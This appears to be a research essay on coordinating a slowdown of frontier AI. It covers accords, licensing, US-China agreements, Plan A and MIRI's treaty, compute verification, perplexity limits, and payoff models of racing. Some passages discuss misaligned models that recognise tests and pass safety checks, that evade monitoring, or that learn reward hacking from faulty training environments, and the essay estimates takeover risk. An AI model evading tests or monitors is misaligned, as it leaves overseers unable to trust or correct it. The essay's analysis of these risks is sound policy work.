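The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord has no speed limit and no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". By Gan's reckoning, it could make a race safer by adding safety work without slowing the race down. A company could pass every audit and still build its next model as fast as its computers allowed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories left open whether its measures might become law.

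In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time.

Such an agreement needs a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and does not depend on a particular set of exam questions.

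Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. Limiting perplexity would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. The exchange is encouraging because the two companies were discussing how to write a common limit, although they still lacked a number to put in it.

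### What governments can require

The US government can already force a company to withdraw a model. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to let officials examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

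This is much stronger than a pledge, since a company can't just decide to ignore it. But a check before release comes too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Companies also can't easily plan around rules they haven't seen, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there, including American and Chinese developers, to assess and reduce systemic risks. These laws cover more companies than Anthropic's pledges do, but they don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

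Amodei wants federal legislation that would limit the speed of AI development. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

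Lifland supports most of these measures but doubts the last one, because researchers have no reliable way to tell when safety has improved enough. He and his colleagues would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure compliance without first settling an argument about alignment. But a cap would restrict harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones, and it could slow safety research unless lawmakers exempted it.

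### What countries have agreed with one another

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call on 9 November, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It is closer to Amodei's idea of coordination among democracies than the White House Accord is, because it is international. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, whose government has the most power over the leading companies, also did not sign.

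The United States and China made a smaller agreement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel could help prevent a war that starts with a malfunction, like Critch's "flash war", but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

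Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. He thought a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country able to deter the other.

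The easy agreements would deal mainly with misuse. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its own AI, testing before release helps only partly, and the speed limit matters most. Alignment researchers would therefore benefit most from the speed limit, which Amodei thinks is the agreement countries are least likely to reach.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario of what a successful agreement could look like. The group spent about a year on it and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

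Plan A slows AI development without stopping it completely. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI advances rapidly under supervision in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, the two countries pause at models about as able as a human genius to allow time for alignment work, and later they deploy millions of these models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the economy grows very fast during the slowdown, and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. A government could therefore accept Plan A without giving up most of what it hopes to gain from AI, though it would have to cope with mass unemployment.

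The two countries would keep 98.5% of AI chips in audited data centres called "whitesites" and let each other see what happens inside, so neither would have to trust the other. The technology for checking this would take an estimated one or two years to develop.

The untracked 1.5% of chips could still support a secret project. If a legal project used a tenth of the tracked chips, a secret project with every untracked chip would have about 15% as many, and the same training run would take it six to seven times as long. If its researchers made training four times as efficient each year, they would make up the difference in about 16 months. In practice, no project could collect all the untracked chips, and many would be old or scattered among small owners. The paper assumes it will take about ten years for untrackable computing power to become enough to matter.

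Lifland explains how the group would try to get there from December 2026. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate. If China appeared determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The group calls this fallback Plan B.

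### MIRI's agreement

Lifland would also accept MIRI's draft treaty, which he calls Plan S. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can safely resume it, so it has no target date like 2040. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI.

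The treaty would measure training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would cover any new model trained with even a tenth as many. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

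The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without registration, perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a realistic rate, so they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A violator would have to link many such clusters secretly or make its training much more efficient. If efficiency rose fourfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve after three years what takes 6.4 × 10²⁵ today. The ban on research is meant largely to prevent such gains.

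The table compares the two designs.

| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting members | The United States and China | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Further progress | Continues under supervision, with a pause in the mid-2030s | Stops until people can continue safely |
| Main threshold | Human-genius ability | 10²⁴ operations in training |
| Chips under supervision | 98.5% of the total | All clusters above the power of 16 H100s |
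| Response to violations | Early detection through audits and mutual transparency | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |

MIRI's threshold is easier to apply because counting operations is easier than judging a model's ability. But a large model would break the rule even if it were harmless, while a small dangerous model might not. Plan A is meant to follow ability more closely, so officials would have to make more disputed judgements about what a model can do.

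Both groups are cautious about their plans' chances. The AI Futures Project considers Plan A "plausible enough to aim for". Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their agreement could prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately. They warned that advances in AI could weaken the agreement and acknowledged that the political will did not exist. MIRI had earlier judged policy efforts of this kind very unlikely to save humanity. So both groups recommend their plans mainly because they think the alternatives are worse.

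Scher and colleagues' technical assessment may already be out of date. By late 2026, AI was doing useful research on its own successors, and people had downloaded open-weight models far more capable than anything available when they wrote. A treaty can stop the next large training run, but it cannot recall those models or guarantee that nobody uses them to look for a more efficient training method.

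### Who must take part?

Very large training runs need huge numbers of chips, which few countries have. The United States and China together have received about 82% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. The remaining 18% is nearly twice China's share, but it is divided among other countries.

China's biggest sites are also much smaller than America's. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

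A handful of governments could control who receives new AI chips, but the United States and China could not do it alone. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips used outside China, and a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Making them requires Dutch lithography machines and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. An agreement would therefore probably need Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea almost from the start.

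Computing capacity also understates China's importance. Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders despite having far fewer chips, so a rule that excluded them because of their small data centres would miss the closest followers.

An agreement would have to include more countries over time. If costs keep falling at the rate Amodei estimated, a project that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1 million in five years. Only a few companies and governments can spend $1 billion on one model, but thousands of organisations could spend $1 million. Restrictions on chips and research would slow this fall in costs, which is why both designs include some control over each country's technology. If the restrictions failed, a two-country agreement would become less useful every year.

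Much therefore depends on how long people need to reduce the risk. A national law might just provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, if the United States achieved the longer lead that Anthropic thinks possible. The AI Futures Project believes making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. Lifland points out that no realistic American lead is that long, and criticises Amodei for seeming to imply that a slowdown in the United States alone could be enough.

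Both could be drawing the right conclusions from their own estimates. The evidence on alignment favours planning for the longer period, since Anthropic still could not fully explain faults in a model it had built and studied. But nobody has shown that the work will take ten years, and if it takes three, a year's slowdown under national law would still be valuable.

### Would China agree?

China first responded to the calls for a slowdown by describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world, so Chinese officials had some reason to see the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

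Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to talk. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has also held 14 rounds of unofficial discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. These contacts show a willingness to talk, but letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a much bigger step.

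Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy rather than build AGI. If so, they might give up little by accepting a limit on superintelligence, but they might also see little reason to agree to one, particularly if inspections exposed military secrets.

Friedman raises a harder objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which Friedman argues are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. An agreement that kept America's lead would look like containment to Beijing, and better verification would not settle which country should be ahead.

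Plan A answers that both countries gain more from avoiding disaster than either loses in relative power. That may persuade leaders who think a race is likely to end in extinction, but it won't persuade those who think the danger is small. Amodei asks for only a modest speed limit and would keep export controls. His offer is easier to defend in Washington, but if Friedman is right, China would probably have less reason to accept it.

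### Could companies simply slow down now?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them over competitors. The challenge is fair, because no law requires a company to develop AI at full speed.

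The companies have partly met it. OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement learning run the month before, and Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. Anthropic later adopted its 14-day waiting period, but that is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to impose on everyone.

Amodei attributes the difference to commercial competition, which puts a company that acts alone at a disadvantage. This is consistent with Gan's model, in which one careful developer achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Amodei's explanation also means Sacks's test cannot distinguish an insincere company from a sincere one that fears losing its influence. A better test would be whether the company supports a rule that burdens it as much as its rivals. The waiting period passes this test fairly well, since it applies to companies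 with significantly more capable new models, and Anthropic often has one.

### Would slowing down give away the lead?

Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

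Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by two months. The best closed models lead the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, by about three months, or by six to seven months in hacking. The later delay of up to five months would exceed the three-month lead but not the lead in hacking. So even a modest American law could use up most of the current lead unless the government also lengthened that lead.

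Amodei would hold China back by other means. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei supports three bills to tighten control over chips and chip technology, and that he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project would pause first and accept losing some of the lead to get an agreement. Its plan is riskier if the talks fail, but it could gain far more time if they succeed.

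### Does the law allow it?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If the leading AI companies privately agreed to delay their next models, customers or officials could accuse them of forming a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government help.

Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle than it may appear. A company can slow itself down, admit evaluators or publish its safety methods without an agreement with a rival. A legal requirement to wait also avoids the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The problem arises mainly with proposals like Altman and Brockman's, if competitors set the limits among themselves. The White House Accord encourages companies to develop standards together, but a president's signature on a voluntary pledge does not exempt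 them from antitrust statutes, as an act of Congress could.

### Who would hold the power?

Even people who want AI to slow down may not want its leading companies to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that competition was producing a dangerous race, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the rules.

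Amodei's later proposals address some of this. Licensed testers and government agencies would examine the models, and officials could block one only through a defined administrative process, so that they could not make arbitrary judgements in secret. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only to shut out competitors would probably not ask for those last two provisions. But the government would gain great power over a technology it also wants for its military, and the safeguards would work only if courts and officials were willing to use them.

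The danger is greater at the global level because no higher court could restrain the United States and China if they ran a regime together. They could use inspections to spy on other countries or invoke the ban to keep the best AI for themselves. To prevent this, Plan A would make AI projects highly transparent, spread the benefits and power of AI widely, and keep decisions reversible for as long as possible. MIRI's design leaves the regime less to abuse in one respect, because it bans everyone from building the more powerful AI that a dictator would want. But it allows members to destroy another country's computers in an emergency, and smaller countries would have to trust them to judge honestly whether there is one.

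## Does a coordination regime need technical research?

Krueger argued that a world able to coordinate could refuse to build AGI until researchers had solved the technical problem. But that world would still need technical work from the start to convince governments that the danger is real, catch cheaters, define the limit everyone must respect, and decide when it is safe to lift that limit.

Only some of this work is alignment research. Engineers could learn to check what a chip is doing without learning anything about how to make an AI behave as intended, but showing that a system is misaligned, or that it no longer is, depends on alignment research.

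### Evidence that the danger is shared

Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. Each scores 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If either government races, there is also some risk of a catastrophe, in which each government would lose 20 points. The table shows a government's average score at two levels of risk (all the figures are invented).

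| Believed risk | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Hold back | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1% | Race | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 20% | Hold back | 3 | −3 |
| 20% | Race | 0 | −2 |

At a 1% risk, a government scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it scores higher by holding back if its rival does too, but it should still race if its rival races. This is called an assurance game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at 5%, where the expected loss of one point cancels the extra point for racing alone.

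Evidence of danger therefore makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. If a government puts the risk at *p* and the chance that its rival will hold back at *q*, it should hold back when

*q* > 0.05/*p*

At a 6% risk of catastrophe, a government must be 83% sure that its rival will comply. At 10% it must be 50% sure, and at 20% it must be 25% sure. Governments therefore need less trust in each other when the evidence of danger is stronger, and they need less of that evidence when they can check compliance better.

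Both governments have to accept the evidence. If one believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 1%, the second will race regardless, and the first will do better by racing too. Plan A's scenario starts from a similar position. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, several alarming incidents convince the US government that events are getting out of control, but its analysts still insist that China would continue if America slowed down alone.

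An alarming incident may not be enough to persuade governments to coordinate, because people can interpret it in different ways. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins, and a foreign government could easily have dismissed them as the result of a badly configured test. An experiment that the government's own scientists could repeat on their own models would be harder to dismiss. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States and China would both benefit from sharing safety tests and safeguards, and that future breakthroughs in them may just as well come from China.

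Governments might also agree to slow down for other reasons. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and lists job losses, inequality and cyberattacks among people's possible concerns. Scher and colleagues also expect some people who don't worry about misalignment to support a halt. But a country concerned about jobs can slow the use of AI at home whatever other countries do. It has much more reason to want a worldwide rule if an AI built elsewhere could kill its citizens.

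### Checking that others comply

Verification begins with finding the chips. Only a few manufacturers make them, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre. To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Governments already know how to do most of this, and very large data centres are hard to hide.

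It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Pretraining a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a small group of chips can run a finished model, so inspectors could restrict the connections between groups. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because a model spends much of that stage producing answers.

Inspectors could also require a data centre to log its work, then rerun random samples on a machine that both sides trust. If a fraction *f* of the log is false and they check *n* samples, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

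1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 300 samples, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who lied about 1% of a data centre's work, however big the data centre was. But this method can't detect work on undeclared chips. The inspectors would also need access to the models, which the owners may consider their most valuable secrets.

Secrecy is already a problem inside one country. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. American companies would presumably want to hide at least as much from Chinese inspectors. One possible solution is cryptography that proves a fact about a computation, such as its size, without revealing the model or the data. Plan A instead makes all AI research public.

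*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down until the tools were ready, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off.

A crude halt needs little new technology, but it would deprive people of the AI they already use. Governments are more likely to accept a regime that lets them keep existing AI, which needs better verification.

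Even modest rules are difficult to check without knowing how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that nearly every form of pacing short of turning off the chips depends on these verified reports. For example, a company might promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research, then secretly use it on unmonitored chips.

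In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to carry out a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

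The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

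Some of that work has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. A rival can learn something from this disclosure but can't yet use it to confirm that Anthropic is keeping to a limit.

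### What should a limit measure?

A limit on training operations is simple to define, but it can miss highly capable models. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. MIRI's proposed limit is a hundred times lower, so it would cover more of the capable models that are trained efficiently, but it would also prohibit more harmless ones.

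Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity as the measure instead, because modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, and other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. Better prediction could therefore be an early sign of new abilities, before anyone knows what to test for. The limits would also use other measurements, and developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

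OpenAI published the perplexity of its own models to start the process, although this helped its competitors. The figures are logarithms, and lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know which ones. He did not propose a figure or a start date for the first limit.

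Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the older pace and less than eight months at the newer one. A regime would need to detect such a change early, and a count of operations could miss it if the improvement came from better methods. But OpenAI used a small sample of text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's way of measuring perplexity had produced the sudden change.

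Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The comparisons below, on Anthropic's own scale of general ability, come from two reports of his article: Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

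| OpenAI model | Perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are also close together, although the models came out almost three years apart. A regime that monitored only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress during those years.

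Kaplan thought developers could game the measure by training a model in a way that makes its perplexity look worse, using almost no extra resources and without weakening the model. Comparisons can mislead even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token.

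Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 800 on the logarithmic scale. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total by the number of letters instead would give both models the same score, so developers could fix this problem more easily than the others.

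Kaplan's third objection is about safety. He argued that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thought carried a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make each new model more dangerous, even if it delayed some of them.

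These objections apply to using perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. Kaplan would also track a model's ability once all its training is done, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would catch o3, but they are harder to apply because developers can game tests of ability too. Evaluators would need methods from alignment research to find out whether a model could evade monitoring if it tried.

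### When could a halt end?

A temporary halt needs a condition for ending it. In Gan's model, delay brings no benefit if nobody learns about safety in the meantime. A real halt would still give people extra years of life before the danger returned. But if researchers had learned nothing by the time it ended, developers would resume the same race, probably with better chips.

MIRI's agreement and Plan A both make further progress depend on safety, but they differ in how researchers would get there.

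| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Before development continues | Researchers solve the critical alignment challenges and countries put safeguards in place | Both countries gain confidence in the safety of their systems |
| Models available for study | Existing models and new ones below the training limit | Increasingly capable models, up to the level of a human genius before the main pause |
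| Expected length | As long as necessary, potentially decades | Superintelligence in 2040 in the scenario |

Scher and colleagues don't want to leave the decision to an ordinary licensing system, because nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. A regulator can't certify a system as safe if no reliable test exists. MIRI's design keeps the halt in place until that changes.

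Plan A relies more on negotiation. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everyone could see almost anything one AI researcher could see and run almost any experiment that researcher could run. Chinese scientists could test an American safety claim themselves instead of trusting a summary. If a government disliked what another country's researchers were doing, the two governments would discuss it and might agree to ban it. However, a secret project could also learn from the open research, which would make tracking chips even more important.

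The AI Futures Project chose its dates to make the scenario concrete, so 2040 is not a deadline. According to the project's advice, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a full stop is better if the agreement is stable and more capable models would do little for safety research or be too dangerous to build. Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and researchers can safely learn from stronger models.

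The same summary warns that treaties don't last forever and gives the example of the START nuclear treaties, which collapsed after about thirty years. If an AI treaty had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40% chance of lasting thirty years and a 63% chance of lasting fifteen. If faster research solved alignment in fifteen years instead of thirty, the treaty would be much more likely to last until then.

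The test for ending a halt must also be hard for a misaligned system to pass. Suppose a new system has an even chance of being aligned, and a test passes 99% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. A system that passes still has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems learn to recognise the test and half of them pass, the chance rises to 34%. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained, so today's tests may become less reliable just as governments need them more.

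A permanent halt would not need such a test. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) writes that people could use a long pause to work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence, or they could "fortify" the pause so that it lasts indefinitely. Fortifying the pause requires no solution to alignment, which supports Krueger's view that coordination could be sufficient. An indefinite pause would still require technical work on verification for as long as chips and training methods kept improving, and people would have to give up the benefits of more advanced AI.

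### Could alignment research make coordination harder?

Alignment research can intensify a race if it makes AI more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular chatbots. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his early work on the method. He thought researchers could hardly make progress on harder alignment problems before trying the basic solutions. He also thought the work had sped up AI only slightly, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would soon have adopted human feedback anyway.

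Christiano added that holding the method back could have left people underestimating what AI could do and led to a more sudden jump when they found out. He did not regard all progress on human feedback as progress on alignment. His account is plausible, but he was judging his own work, and nobody can observe how investors would have reacted to a weaker ChatGPT. Even if he was right about the timing, the case shows that a safety method can become part of the product that companies compete on.

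False reassurance is a greater danger to an agreement. In the payoff table, governments have a reason to restrain each other only while they believe the risk is above 5%. If developers train away the visible faults and leave the hidden ones, governments may estimate the risk at 4% when it is 20%, and start racing.

A real improvement can have a similar effect, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. If research lowered the risk from 20% to 4%, two governments that had been holding back would have a reason to race.

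Research could also leave each government confident that its own AI is safe but not that its rival's is. Suppose each puts the risk from its own AI at 1% and the risk from its rival's at 20%, and the risk depends only on the winner's AI. If the rival holds back, racing scores 3.8 points and holding back scores 3. If the rival races and each side has an even chance of winning, racing scores about −0.1 and holding back scores −3. Racing scores higher in both cases. Fear of the rival's AI supported restraint when each government feared its own AI equally, but here it gives each a reason to race.

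Secret safety research is the most likely to have this effect, because a government can see its own successes but not its rival's. If both governments could run the same tests on both countries' models, they would be more likely to agree on the size of the risk. They would also learn sooner if a method that seemed to make one country's AI safe had failed on the other's.

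## What can researchers usefully do without a regime?

Researchers and funders have to choose what to support without knowing whether governments will ever agree on a global regime. They can fund or do alignment research, which may lower the risk with or without a regime, or governance work, which may make a regime more likely. The better choice depends on how likely a regime is, how much alignment research helps without one, and how much difference their own effort can make.

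### Comparing research with governance

If *p* is the chance of a regime, the value of an advance in research is

*p* × (risk reduction with a regime) + (1 − *p*) × (risk reduction without one)

In Gan's model, doubling the yield of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by 31 percentage points if three developers race, and by about 2 if a common rule binds them. Suppose that the common rule stands for a global regime and has a 10% chance of coming about. Doubling the yield is then worth

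0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 31 ≈ 28 points

The rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, so each percentage point added to the chance of a rule lowers the overall risk by about 0.7 points. A political campaign would have to raise that chance from 10% to about 50% to reduce the risk as much as doubling the yield would.

This is only an illustration, because the 10% is invented and the 75% is an assumption that Gan borrowed. The comparison is also unfair to governance, because no single researcher or funder could double the productivity of everyone's safety research. A 25% increase in yield is worth about 8 points, or a third of a point for each 1%. By that measure, adding one percentage point to the chance of a rule is worth about as much as making the whole field 2% more productive, though the model doesn't show which is easier.

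People who work on governance also have goals other than a rule that slows AI for years. Gan's results allow a rough comparison of four changes to the race.

| Change | Risk of catastrophe | Value of adding one percentage point to its chance |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 6% | 0.69 points |
| No commercial prize for speed | 12% | 0.63 points |
| Each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds | 33% | 0.42 points |
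| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 0.28 points |

The one-year rule is less than half as valuable as the unlimited one, but it is the better goal if a campaign can raise its chance of adoption by three times as much. Companies might reduce the reward for moving quickly by agreeing to share their profits. Strict liability could make developers account for more of the risk they create, although no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

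### If research achieves little in a race

The comparison depends mostly on the 31 points, which require racing developers to learn a lot about safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the same 18-month takeoff and puts the hazard at its end at 1.2 a month, compared with 5.6 if developers had learned nothing, so in the model they remove nearly four fifths of the final hazard while moving at full speed.

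MIRI's pessimism implies that researchers working without a regime would remove hardly any of the risk. Herd, who does not speak for MIRI, summarised its position as doom being about 99% likely. The table shows how the comparison changes as research becomes less useful in a race.

| Reduction in racing risk from doubling the yield | Value of doubling the yield | Added chance of a rule worth the same |
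|---|---|---|
| 31 points | 28 points | 41 percentage points |
| 10 points | 9 points | 13 percentage points |
| 1 point | 1.1 points | 1.6 percentage points |
| 0 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 percentage points |

The ranking reverses in the last row, where adding one percentage point to the chance of a rule does more good than doubling the yield of all safety research. If the risk in a race were 99%, that percentage point would be worth even more, about 0.9 points. MIRI can therefore sensibly spend most of its money on pursuing a treaty even if it thinks one is very unlikely.

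Someone who thinks a race carries a 25% risk should value governance less, because Gan's common rule would then lower the risk by only 21 percentage points, and each percentage point added to the chance of adopting the rule would lower it by about 0.2. Much of the disagreement over careers and grants therefore comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

### How much political will is there?

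Several situations are possible between an all-out race and a global regime. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted them by how much political will there is to reduce the risk, and added a Plan E for a world with almost none. Charbel Raphael, who criticised the framework, listed each situation's probability alongside its risk of AI takeover.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Chance | Risk of takeover |
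|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
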